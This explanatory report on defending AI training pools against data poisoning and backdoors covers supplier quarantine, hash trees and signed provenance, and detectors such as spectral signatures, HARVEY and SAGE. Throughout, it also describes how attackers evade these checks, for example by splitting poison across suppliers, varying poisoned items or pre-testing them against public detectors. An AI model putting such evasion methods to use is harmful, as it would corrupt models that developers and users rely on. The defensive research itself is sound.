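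Suppose the search finds 90 of the 100 imitation gibberish documents and none of the imitation notes. If real gibberish documents are as easy to find as the imitations, the 60 found earlier were about 90% of a total of about 67, so about seven are still missing. With only 100 test documents, the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 95%, which would put the total between 63 and 73. Because the search missed every imitation note, it would probably have found no real ones whether the pool contained none or hundreds.

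Seeding can also test whether two searches tend to miss the same documents, because the developer knows how many test documents both of them missed. Suppose one search finds 60 of 100 test documents and the other finds 50. If the searches were independent, about 20 documents would escape both. If 30 escape both, then 40 were found by both, 20 by only the first search and 10 by only the second, so the odds ratio is 40 × 30 / (20 × 10) = 6. Applying that ratio to the real poison multiplies the estimate of missing documents by six, from 20 to 120.

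These results all describe the test documents and apply to real poison only if it is similar. The developer can imitate only known attacks, and an attacker who knows the common filters will write documents that avoid them, so real poison is likely to be harder to find than the imitations. Software researchers had a related worry about planted defects. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* argues that estimators need testing on naturally occurring defects before anyone relies on them. On two real requirements documents from a student course, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

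### Suppliers with no known poison

The developer also has to judge suppliers whose documents have all passed the search. Call a supplier compromised if any document under its name is poisoned. Suppose the developer initially believed that any given supplier had a 2% chance of being compromised, and that the search had a 50% chance of detecting a compromised supplier. The search then finds nothing in one supplier's documents.

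Imagine 1,000 such suppliers. About 20 are compromised, and the search notices 10 of them. That leaves 990 with no known poison, of which 10 are compromised, or about 1%. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(compromised, given nothing found) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0101

A clean result from this search therefore roughly halves the developer's suspicion, for example from 10% to about 5%. Repeating the same search would not halve it again, because it would probably miss the same documents. Even if all 60 poisoned documents came from one supplier, a 1% risk for each of the other 39 suppliers would mean about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them was compromised, assuming the risks were independent.

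No one has measured how often suppliers are compromised, so the 2% is a judgement, and the developer should try several values. Seeding can help estimate the 50% chance of noticing a compromised supplier, but it measures the chance of finding a single poisoned document, and the developer needs to find only one of a supplier's poisoned documents to notice the supplier. If its misses are independent, a search that detects 1% of poisoned documents has a 50% chance of noticing a supplier with 69 of them, but only about a 10% chance of noticing one with ten.

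The remaining suppliers are more likely to be compromised if one attacker may have reached several suppliers. Suppose the 60 documents came from three unrelated suppliers and all contain the same rare trigger. The attacker may have posted them on websites that many suppliers copy, or may have had access to the developer's own storage. Say the developer now sees a 50% chance of a widespread attack, in which each remaining supplier has a 30% chance of being compromised. Without a widespread attack, the chance is still 2%. Before any further search, each of the other 37 suppliers then has a 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16% chance of being compromised. Searching one of them and finding nothing lowers its chance only to about 9%.

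If the search finds nothing at any of the 37 suppliers, how much further suspicion should fall depends on whether its chances of detecting each compromised supplier are independent. If it has an independent 50% chance of detecting each one, a widespread attack would almost certainly have shown up somewhere, and the probability that any given supplier is compromised returns to about 1%. But the attacker may have written all the remaining poisoned documents in one style, which the search either can or can't detect. In that case, 37 clean results are partly evidence that the search can't detect that style, and the probability for each supplier is about 13%.

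## Deciding which suppliers and shards to set aside

The two searches found 80 poisoned documents, all from two of the 40 suppliers. If the attacker had spread them evenly, each supplier would have had two. The developer will delete the 80, but must also decide how much of the apparently clean data around them to set aside, because whoever planted them may have used the same route to plant others that both searches missed.

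Setting documents aside means moving them into isolated storage, where nobody trains on them but investigators can still examine them. Unlike a search, this can remove poison that no inspector would recognise, provided it came from the same source as the known poison.

### Tracing the poison to its source

The developer traces a poisoned document back through its records. These may show which upload it arrived in, which account sent the upload, which supplier owned the account, when the supplier collected the document, and which programs later processed it. Each of these facts defines a group of documents that the attacker might have reached. The figures below, apart from those for items and suppliers, are invented to show how quickly the amount of data set aside can grow.

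| Level | What the developer sets aside | Documents | Share of pool |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Item | The known poisoned documents | 80 | 0.0008% |
| Upload | The four uploads that contained them | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Account | Everything from the three accounts that sent those uploads | 90,000 | 0.9% |
| Supplier | Everything from both suppliers | 500,000 | 5% |
| Collection date | Everything that any supplier collected in the same two weeks | 800,000 | 8% |
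| Processing step | Everything that passed through the same text converter | 4,000,000 | 40% |

How much to set aside depends on how the attacker got in. If someone altered a single upload in transit, the developer can keep the supplier's other uploads. If a contractor planted the documents, or a thief used the contractor's password, everything from that account is suspect. But an attacker with one account may have others, so keeping the supplier's other accounts is safe only if the supplier checks who is behind each one. If the supplier keeps no record of accounts, the developer has to set aside everything the supplier sent. In the table, that means setting aside another 410,000 documents.

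The collection date matters most for web data. When a lapsed domain changes hands, the pages that suppliers downloaded earlier still came from the original owner, so the developer needs to set aside only later downloads from that domain. If an attacker edited a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, the developer can replace that copy with a version saved after volunteers undid the edit.

A compromised processing program requires setting aside the most data, because it may have handled documents from many suppliers. But the developer can recover most of that data by running a clean program on the original documents, if they still exist. The NSA recommends documenting every permanent alteration and storing the altered item as a new entry, which preserves the original.

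If an intruder planted the poison in the developer's own storage, the supplier names on the documents will identify the wrong source. To check, the developer can compare the documents' hashes with those the suppliers took before delivery. If they match, the poison was there before the developer received the data. If they don't, someone altered the data later, and setting aside the two suppliers' data would not remove any other documents the intruder altered.

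The developer should also look for anything the two suppliers have in common. If both copied the poisoned documents from one website, a third supplier may have copied that site too. The developer should also find and set aside any translations, summaries or new training examples made from the suspect documents.

Counting the documents removed can understate the harm to a model. If one of the two suppliers provided most of the pool's medical text, losing that text would hurt a medical model much more than you would expect from losing 2.5% of the documents.

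### Hashes, hash trees and signatures

A single hash of the whole pool would show that something had changed but not what. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, also shows where. Suppose there are four documents. The developer hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes those in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  
h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  
root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If someone changes document 3, then h₃, h₃₄ and the root change, but h₁₂ stays the same. Anyone with the original tree can trace the change to the second pair, and then to document 3.

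The tree also gives a short proof that a document belongs to the pool. For document 3, the developer supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The recipient hashes the document, combines the result with those two values and checks that the answer equals the published root. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, the number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. A proof for a pool of 10 million documents needs about 24.

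The developer can give each supplier its own branch of the tree. After setting two suppliers aside, the developer calculates a new root from the other 38 branches. Anyone who kept the original 40 branch hashes can confirm that those 38 are unchanged.

A hash tree can protect labels as well as files. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a system that hashes each item's identifier and label together with its files, so that changing only a label changes the root. The training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if the root is wrong.

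None of this helps if an attacker can replace both the data and the published hash. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a system for checking model files, points out that a comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected hash. A supplier can guard against this by sending a signed manifest, a list of files and their hashes with a digital signature. Anyone with the supplier's public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the matching secret key. An intruder without that key could alter a file and its hash but could not sign the new list.

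Signed records can also link datasets to the models trained on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that list a training run's datasets, their hashes and the rules for sampling from them, along with the code and settings. Each statement is tied to the hash of the finished model, so when a supplier turns out to be compromised, the developer can look up which models were trained on its data.

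### Bills of materials and provenance standards

A bill of materials lists a product's components. It has long been common for software, and governments are now extending it to AI. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended ten fields for each dataset, including its hash, its provenance and any other dataset it largely derives from. The provenance field covers which organisations contributed data, how they collected it, and how it was later processed or labelled.

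A bill of materials can show that a pool contains a certain supplier's data, but it may not be enough to trace a document to its supplier. The working group's example of a dataset hash covers the whole dataset file, so a developer could fill in the fields with one hash and a list of 40 suppliers and still be unable to tell which one sent a given document. The recommendations are voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill of materials isn't sufficient without other security tools.

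The common file formats for these inventories also have gaps. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), SPDX can hold file hashes but has no structured way to record a dataset's versions or history. CycloneDX can list different versions but has no systematic way to link them to particular models. Both gaps would slow a developer who needed to know which models were trained on poisoned data. *TAIBOM* proposes a rival format, so its criticism may be biased.

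An inventory may also be wrong. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that new US guidance for software in general adds hashes and the author's signature to the minimum fields, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the list is accurate or complete. A supplier could sign an inventory that omits a subcontractor, and the signature would still be valid.

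A common standard for provenance records is still in draft. The standards body OASIS released version 1.0 of its format for public comment in May 2026 (*Data Provenance (DPS) TC*, 2026). OASIS wants organisations to label databases, tables and columns, which would help a company track where a type of information came from. But a column of text may contain documents from all 40 suppliers, so the developer would still need a supplier's name on every row.

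### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025, NSA, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and other partners published guidance on handling data from the supplier to the training run. Under this guidance, suppliers should certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious material when they published it. Recipients should check hashes when they download the data and discard whatever fails. The data should then go into a signed database where users can add entries but nobody can secretly rewrite the history, and whoever makes a change should sign it. The developer should check the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

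*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it. It also advises them to require a bill of materials for AI systems.

European rules cover more of what investigators will need after an incident. *EN 304 223* (2025), from the standards body ETSI, requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers their datasets, partly for incident response. It also says that organisations running AI systems should be able to restore a known good version. AI News reports that developers must record the web address and acquisition time of each source of public training data. A developer could use these records to find everything that came from a lapsed domain after it was sold. In the United States, NIST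 is drafting security controls for AI developers and expects to finish them in 2027, according to its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026).

All of this advice is hard to apply to web crawls, because pages change constantly for ordinary reasons and nobody has an authoritative original to hash. NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controlled one domain, but it would be less useful against the automated comment posting that Graf and colleagues studied, since a program can post the same text on thousands of sites. NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until better safeguards exist.

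### A test for suppliers that a selector favours

So far the developer has only considered suppliers whose data is known to contain poison. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can raise suspicion about a supplier before anyone has identified a poisoned item.

For fine-tuning, developers often train on only part of a pool, using a program called a selector to score every item and keep the highest scorers. A malicious supplier can submit poisoned items that score well, so that the selected data contains a higher proportion of poison than the pool. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, 93 of 1,488 items were poisoned, and the selector chose 223 items, including all 93 poisoned ones. Models trained on the chosen items wrote insecure code in as many as 56 of 90 tests, compared with none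 for models trained on clean data.

The test compares how many of a supplier's items the selector chose with how many it would have chosen by chance. If a pool has *N* items, a supplier contributed *n* of them, and the selector keeps *k*, then the number chosen from that supplier follows the hypergeometric distribution, provided that selection has nothing to do with who the supplier is:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) × C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k)

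C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The average count is *kn*/*N*. The developer adds up the probabilities of the observed count and all higher counts, and a very small total is a warning.

Suppose a selector chose 2,000 documents from the original pool of 10 million. Each supplier contributed one-fortieth of the pool, so by chance it would have about 50 documents chosen, with a standard deviation of about seven. One supplier has 80. The probability that a given supplier would have 80 or more by chance is about one in 22,000.

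With 40 suppliers to test, one may well look unusual by luck. Ren and colleagues allow for this with Holm's method, which limits the chance of flagging any supplier wrongly. To keep that chance at 5%, the method flags the most extreme supplier only if its probability is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. In this example, that requires at least 73 chosen documents, so the supplier with 80 is flagged.

A good supplier can be flagged in the same way. If experts wrote and edited its documents, the selector might choose them 1.6 times as often as average, which also gives 80. The test assumes all suppliers are equally good, so a low probability shows only that the selector chose this supplier's documents more often than chance would explain. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to review the supplier, taking its data quality into account, not as proof of malice.

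Good suppliers are even more likely to be flagged when the selector keeps more documents. If it kept 400,000, each supplier would have about 10,000 chosen, give or take 97. A supplier whose documents were just 5% more likely to be chosen would have about 10,500, which would happen by chance less than once in a million. But 40 extra poisoned documents would be well within the normal variation. If the selector kept only 2,000, the same 40 would raise the supplier's count from about 50 to about 90. The test therefore suits small fine-tuning sets, and it can't be used when the developer trains on the whole pool, because every document is chosen.

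An attacker can also weaken the test by splitting the poison among suppliers. When Ren and colleagues spread it across six, the test with Holm's method detected it in only 28.5% of trials for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code. A less strict correction raised those figures to about 48% and 34%. False alarms were rare, but only under the test's assumption that items are assigned to suppliers at random. In simulations of that case, the test with Holm's method flagged at least one supplier 2.9% to 5.1% of the time.

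The second defence needs no supplier records. It keeps only items that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly, because poisoned items that rank highly with one often rank low with the other. This excluded all 93 poisoned items in the insecure-code experiment and reduced the harm from false facts by 75%.

### When the records are correct but misleading

NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication. An honest supplier that downloads an altered page will therefore pass it on with a flawless record. Setting that supplier aside removes its copy, but the poisoned page may still be online, and other suppliers may have collected it.

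Merging data can erase the link between a document and its supplier. Suppose a developer shuffles the pool before saving it in shards and keeps no supplier labels. The 80 poisoned documents would then be scattered over about 77 of the 1,000 shards. Setting those shards aside would remove 770,000 documents but leave more than 90% of the two suppliers' other documents in the pool. If each document had a supplier label, the developer could instead remove all of the two suppliers' documents, but would have to rewrite all 1,000 shards.

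Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, causes a subtler problem. Suppose five suppliers sent the same poisoned page, and the developer kept only the first supplier's copy, so the records link the page to that supplier alone. If the developer sets that supplier aside and rebuilds the pool from the original deliveries, deduplication will keep one of the other four copies, and the poisoned page will return under the name of a supplier with no known problems.

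To prevent this, the developer should keep a record of every supplier that sent a document, even after deleting the extra copies, and should block the hashes of known poison. Blocking a hash stops only exact copies. An extra space changes the hash, so the developer also needs a program that finds near-duplicates.

### Proofs about the training data

A customer may want evidence that the developer left out the two suppliers' data. Most systems that check training data can only show that a model used particular data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method that can also show that a model did not use it. The method checks a random sample of the training process because full cryptographic proofs of training take a lot of computation, and several work only for tiny models.

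A proof that a model was not trained on a supplier's files is only as useful as the records of which files came from that supplier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and notes that many widely used datasets have missing or ambiguous records. If the records attribute some of a supplier's documents to another supplier, the developer can prove that the model never used the first supplier's listed files even though it was trained on the misattributed documents.

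Even a valid proof can create false confidence. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examined nine schemes for proving that a model has passed an audit. Many use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, such as the model itself. Six of the nine were at least partly vulnerable to a company that knew the audit data in advance. In one demonstration, a model that could pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit data scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked, but it certified the model's performance only on the audit data.

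In those attacks, the company that trained the model was the cheat, whereas the developer in the running example is the potential victim, but a similar remedy applies. Luck and colleagues recommend testing a model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. Similarly, a developer auditing a supplier can make the supplier publish the root of its hash tree before the developer chooses which documents to inspect. The supplier then can't clean up those documents without changing the root.

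### Quarantining the two suppliers

In the running example, suppose the 80 documents match the hashes that the two suppliers took before delivery, so they were poisoned before the data arrived. Neither supplier can identify which account submitted them, so the developer can't justify keeping anything else from either supplier and sets both aside.

Each supplier fills 25 shards, so setting aside two suppliers removes 50 shards containing 500,000 documents. That leaves 9.5 million documents in 950 shards from 38 suppliers. The developer loses 499,920 documents with no known poison, or about 600 million of the pool's 12 billion tokens. If the estimated 20 undiscovered poisoned documents came from the same two suppliers, this removes them as well.

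The developer should keep an isolated copy of the 50 shards, even though NSA advises against storing suspicious data. That advice is sensible for the storage that feeds training, but investigators may find the trigger in the shards, and searchers can use the known poison as examples when looking elsewhere. If one supplier later traces its poisoned documents to a single account, the developer could also consider taking back the rest of that supplier's documents.

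The quarantine does nothing about poison that another attacker planted elsewhere, so the developer still has to search the other 38 suppliers' documents.

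## Searching the rest for more poison

To search the remaining 9.5 million documents, the developer needs a program that scores each one and flags the most suspicious. Recall and precision measure how well such a search works. Recall is the share of the poisoned documents that the program flags, and precision is the share of the flagged documents that are poisoned.

When poison is rare, even a good search has low precision. Suppose 250 poisoned documents remain, and a search flags all of them along with 1% of the clean ones. Of the roughly 95,000 documents flagged, only one in 380 is poisoned. The developer can still remove them all, because losing 1% of the pool does little damage. Low recall is more dangerous, because the poisoned documents the search misses go into training.

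### Items that stand out inside a model

A poisoned picture can look ordinary to a person and still produce unusual activity inside a model. A model that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a sticker is responding to different features than it would in a real speed limit sign. Researchers first searched for poison by looking for this difference in the model's internal representations of its training items.

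Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. For each class, they take the list of numbers R(xᵢ) with which a late layer of the network describes picture *i*, and subtract the class average R̄. They then find the direction *v* in which these lists vary most, and score each picture by its distance from the average in that direction:

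τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Finally, they delete the highest-scoring pictures and retrain. They delete one and a half times as many pictures as the most they expect to be poisoned, so the user has to guess that maximum in advance.

When they added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, one round of deletion usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst of their main tests, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time.

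Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the poisoned items are far enough from the clean ones on average. With μ for the average description of each group, σ² for a limit on the spread within each group, and ε for the poisoned share, the condition is:

‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The gap must be wider when the poison is rarer. If 250 of the developer's 9.5 million documents are poisoned, ε is 0.0026%, and the gap has to be about 44 times as wide as it had to be in the experiments, where ε was 5%. The method might work with a narrower gap, but the proof would not apply.

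*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) instead divides each class into two clusters by the activity in the network's last hidden layer. Even clean data gets divided in two, so the user needs another test to tell whether one cluster is poisoned. In the experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The user can also retrain without the small cluster and classify its items with the new model. If the model puts most of them in another class, their labels were probably false. The method also worked on text, where the researchers had added a made-up signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative.

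A later method, SPECTRE, estimates each class's average and spread in a way that a few outliers can't distort. It then rescales the data so that the directions in which poisoned items deviate stand out more (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*).

These methods can reach high recall by flagging much of the dataset. Li and colleagues tested two of them on CIFAR-10, using 500 poisoned pictures with a faint pattern spread across them. The spectral method found 88.3% of the poison, but only 1.3% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned, so it flagged roughly 34,000 of the 50,000. Activation clustering found 99.1% and flagged about 22,500. Neither method suits a pool of web text very well. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Gradient* that such detectors expect poisoned items to share a label and form a separate cluster, and most web text has no labels.

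### Items that a model learns too easily

A model usually learns poisoned items more easily than clean ones, because a trigger is a simple and reliable clue to the attacker's label. Several earlier search methods used this fact to train a model on clean items and then identify the poison by comparison. HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), instead trains a model to learn the backdoor and little else, then flags the items that this model classifies most confidently.

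HARVEY begins by training a model briefly on all the data. The half of the items that the model fits best become the first suspects. A new model then trains on the suspects and unlearns the rest. For every item in the dataset, the program calculates a loss:

L = C(1 − p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the item's own label, and C is a constant. The program flags items with a loss below C/2, meaning those with *p* above 50%. Of the flagged items, the half that the model fits best become the suspects for the next round, and the process repeats for 20 rounds.

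By then the model is so specialised that it also flags many clean items from the class the attacker chose. To recover them, the program checks the flagged items with the model from the first round, which can still recognise some ordinary pictures. It returns items with a high loss on that model to the clean set.

HARVEY found 98.5% to 100% of the poison in tests of six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with a standard network. Of the pictures it flagged, 56% to 75% were poisoned, and after retraining the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried to defeat it by filling the data with copies of one clean picture, which a model also learns easily. HARVEY then discarded more clean pictures and accuracy fell by up to about five points, but the attacks still succeeded less than 3% of the time.

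Most of these tests used datasets in which 10% of the pictures were poisoned. In the developer's pool, 250 poisoned documents would be nearly 4,000 times rarer. The first suspects would almost all be clean, and web text contains plenty of harmless material that is easy to learn, such as licence notices and cookie warnings. HARVEY might train a model that specialises in those.

### Finding some items that are clean

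Many detectors compare suspect items with a reference set that is supposed to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of poison in that set. One poisoned picture in a reference set of 100 cut a leading detector's recall from almost 100% to 3%. With a method for removing backdoors from trained models, eight poisoned pictures among 1,000 raised the attack success rate from 13% to 82%.

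Having people check the reference set may not prevent this. Zeng and colleagues found that people were much better than existing programs at noticing poison with false labels, though they still missed some of it. When the attacker had altered the picture slightly and left the label correct, people did little better than chance. Han and colleagues report that the study had 48 professional annotators inspect pictures from 16 attacks, and that they missed over 86% of the poison with correct labels, an inspector sensitivity of less than 14%. The study used pictures, and people may do better or worse with text.

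Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, relies on poisoned data being different enough from clean data that a model trained on one does badly on the other. It searches for the two-way split of the dataset that gives the highest loss when a model is trained on one part and tested on the other. Because there are too many possible splits to try them all, the program gives each item a weight for how likely it is to belong to one part, and gradually adjusts the weights to raise the loss. It repeats this with slightly altered copies of the items, combines the results and keeps the items most likely to be clean. Under a wide range of attacks, the sets it chose contained no poison.

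Finding some clean items is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse, deleting the 1,000 pictures it ranked least likely to be clean. This found at most 105 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average. Meta-Sift could give the developer a reference set, but it can't show that the other documents are clean.

### Searching from confirmed poison

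A clean reference set shows only what ordinary data look like, so a detector that relies on it alone has to treat anything unusual as suspicious. The developer also has 80 documents known to be poisoned. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for this situation. It compares each remaining item with a few confirmed clean and poisoned examples.

SAGE needs a network that gives similar descriptions to similar pictures. Han and colleagues train one on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. At each step, they split a batch of pictures into references and queries, then predict each query's label by averaging the references' labels, giving more weight to references whose descriptions are closer to the query's. Training improves these predictions by making the descriptions of pictures in the same class more similar. The researchers then freeze the network so that it can't overfit the few confirmed examples.

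For the search itself, the references are 22 verified pictures from the suspect dataset: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and two poisoned ones. The score of picture *i* is:

gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the 22 verified pictures. The similarity sᵢⱼ between pictures *i* and *j* is at most 1, gⱼ is 1 if picture *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much more weight the closest pictures get. SAGE removes every picture with a score of at least 0.5.

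Suppose τ is 10, and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned examples and 0.5 to each of the 20 clean ones. The poisoned examples contribute 2 × e⁹, or about 16,200, and the clean ones 20 × e⁵, or about 3,000. The score is 16,200/19,200, or 0.84, so SAGE removes the picture. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the score would be 0.42 and SAGE would keep the picture.

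Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three attacks without triggers, including Witches' Brew, each at three strengths. CIFAR-10 contained 500 poisoned pictures each time, and SAGE found at least 480 of them on average. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, and between a third and a half of those were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. A competing method called EPIC did equally well against one version of Witches' Brew, but it removed about 20,000 pictures, while SAGE removed 900. SAGE also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.3 to 5.1 points.

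It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training pictures. It found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures there, although the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. That is a fall from six successes to two in 20 trials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

SAGE also left many backdoors partly working. In these tests on CIFAR-10, 1% of the training images were poisoned, all with correct labels. The figures are attack success rates after each defence.

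| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |

In the three "Wicked" attacks, the attacker chooses which pictures to poison instead of poisoning them at random. The older methods worked against Narcissus but barely affected some of the Wicked attacks. SAGE lowered the success rates of all four attacks, but one still worked 46% of the time, which is dangerous. Another method, FLARE, cut all four success rates to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell below 56%.

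The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisoned pictures instead of two, and removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean pictures. A pool of text has no classes, so the developer would need verified clean documents of every common kind, such as news, code and forum posts. Han and colleagues tested only pictures and warn that other kinds of data need separate tests. If SAGE removed the same share of clean items as in the CIFAR-10 tests without triggers, the developer would lose between 50,000 and 100,000 clean documents, or about 1% of the pool.

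A more serious problem is that SAGE relies on the remaining poison resembling the confirmed poison. In the experiments, one attack produced all the poison. The developer's 80 examples came from two suppliers whose documents are already in quarantine. Any poison from the other 38 suppliers is more likely to come from a different attacker, and may look nothing like the 80 examples. SAGE would be more useful for checking whether the same attacker also reached other suppliers.

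### Tracing a bad output to its causes

Poison forensics works backwards from something a model did wrong to the training items responsible. Li and colleagues' method, for example, needs one misclassified picture. The influence functions behind it are based on this product:

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here *z* is the misclassified picture with the label the model gave it, and zᵢ is a training item. Each gradient ∇L describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on *z* or zᵢ. If the two gradients are similar, training on zᵢ pushes the model towards the bad output. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the error as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for that curvature.

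On their own, these scores are imprecise. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, a leading version found all the poison, but only 2.9% of what it flagged was poisoned. Li and colleagues raised that to 13.3% by measuring how the scores changed when they altered the misclassified picture. Using more misclassified pictures also helps. On a dataset of larger pictures with a corner patch as the trigger, precision rose from 49% with one to 67% with five.

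Using the full Hessian takes too much computation for a large language model. Reddy and colleagues only need to rank training examples, so they leave it out and compare gradients. They calculate gradients for the last four blocks of a small model, compress them to 64 numbers per layer, and rank each training example by how closely its gradient matches those of known bad responses. With eight high-end processors, they scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour. At that speed, the developer's documents would take about ten hours to score if they are of similar length.

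To test the ranking, they used two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They compared 6,000 insecure code examples with 6,000 secure ones, using the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions as the target. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for the other. Guessing would give 50%. Even 86.5% is weak for finding rare poison. If that rate held for the developer's pool, an average poisoned document would rank below about 1.3 million clean ones.

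The ranking is more useful when the developer can discard a lot of data. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe responses, then trained several small models on the rest. They attacked each model with strings of characters chosen to make it comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 37% of the time on a Qwen model, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data. Nobody had planted poison in Tulu 3, so the experiment provides little evidence about recall for deliberate attacks.

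The developer has no bad output to trace, but may get one from the small models trained on known poison to test the threshold. If the trigger makes one of those models produce bad output, the developer can rank the 9.5 million documents against that output. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining their method with poison detectors but haven't tested it. They also found that gradients from one model don't always help explain another model's responses.

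### Language models as judges and forecasters

A language model can screen each document for content that looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues also tested this, using an 8-billion-parameter model to rate every Tulu 3 example for safety and then removing the 20% rated least safe. The attack on the Qwen model still succeeded 47.3% of the time, almost the same as with no filtering, because the harmful effect came largely from examples that looked harmless.

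In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can read a dataset and predict how training on it will change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The forecasting model had to estimate the chance that training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given behaviour.

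Leading language models were poor at this when asked directly. The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

Chen, Lee and colleagues then divided the task into steps. One model samples the dataset and reports any harmful patterns, and another scores how strongly and how broadly those patterns would push a model towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combines the scores with how common the behaviour generally is after training and how often the target model already shows it. This raised the result to 0.801. On a test set where the behaviour increased in half the cases, the forecasts were right 69.7% of the time.

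The forecasts also helped a language model choose more accurately which individual examples to delete from a mixture of harmless and harmful ones. When the researchers filtered ordinary chat data this way, models trained on the result usually gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations.

This method would probably miss rare poison. The datasets had about 1,000 examples each, and when the researchers mixed harmful examples into ordinary chat data, at least 10% of the mixture was harmful. The forecaster reads only 100 to 200 examples, which is enough to notice a pattern that common. If 250 of the developer's 9.5 million documents were poisoned, a random sample of 200 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one. The developer could have the model read every document, but would then again be relying on its judgement of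 single documents.

### Why an empty search is not a certificate

Suppose the developer runs several of these searches on the 9.5 million documents, has people read whatever they flag, and confirms no new poison. At first sight, this looks like enough to rule out 250 poisoned documents. If the whole process had just a 1.2% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it would find at least one of the 250 about 95% of the time:

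1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

Most of the searches above found far more than 1.2% of the poison in their tests. Even a search with 50% recall, followed by readers who recognise only 14% of the poison it flags, would catch 7% of the total.

These figures apply only to the attacks that were tested. Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but did almost nothing against the Wicked attacks, and a developer who had tested it only on Narcissus would have trusted it too much. The misses also may not be independent, since one attacker may have written all 250 documents in a style that the search can't detect.

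A malicious supplier can also run these published methods on its own documents and submit only those that pass. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade SAGE by making the poisoned items less alike. They expect this to make each item less effective, but they haven't tested by how much.

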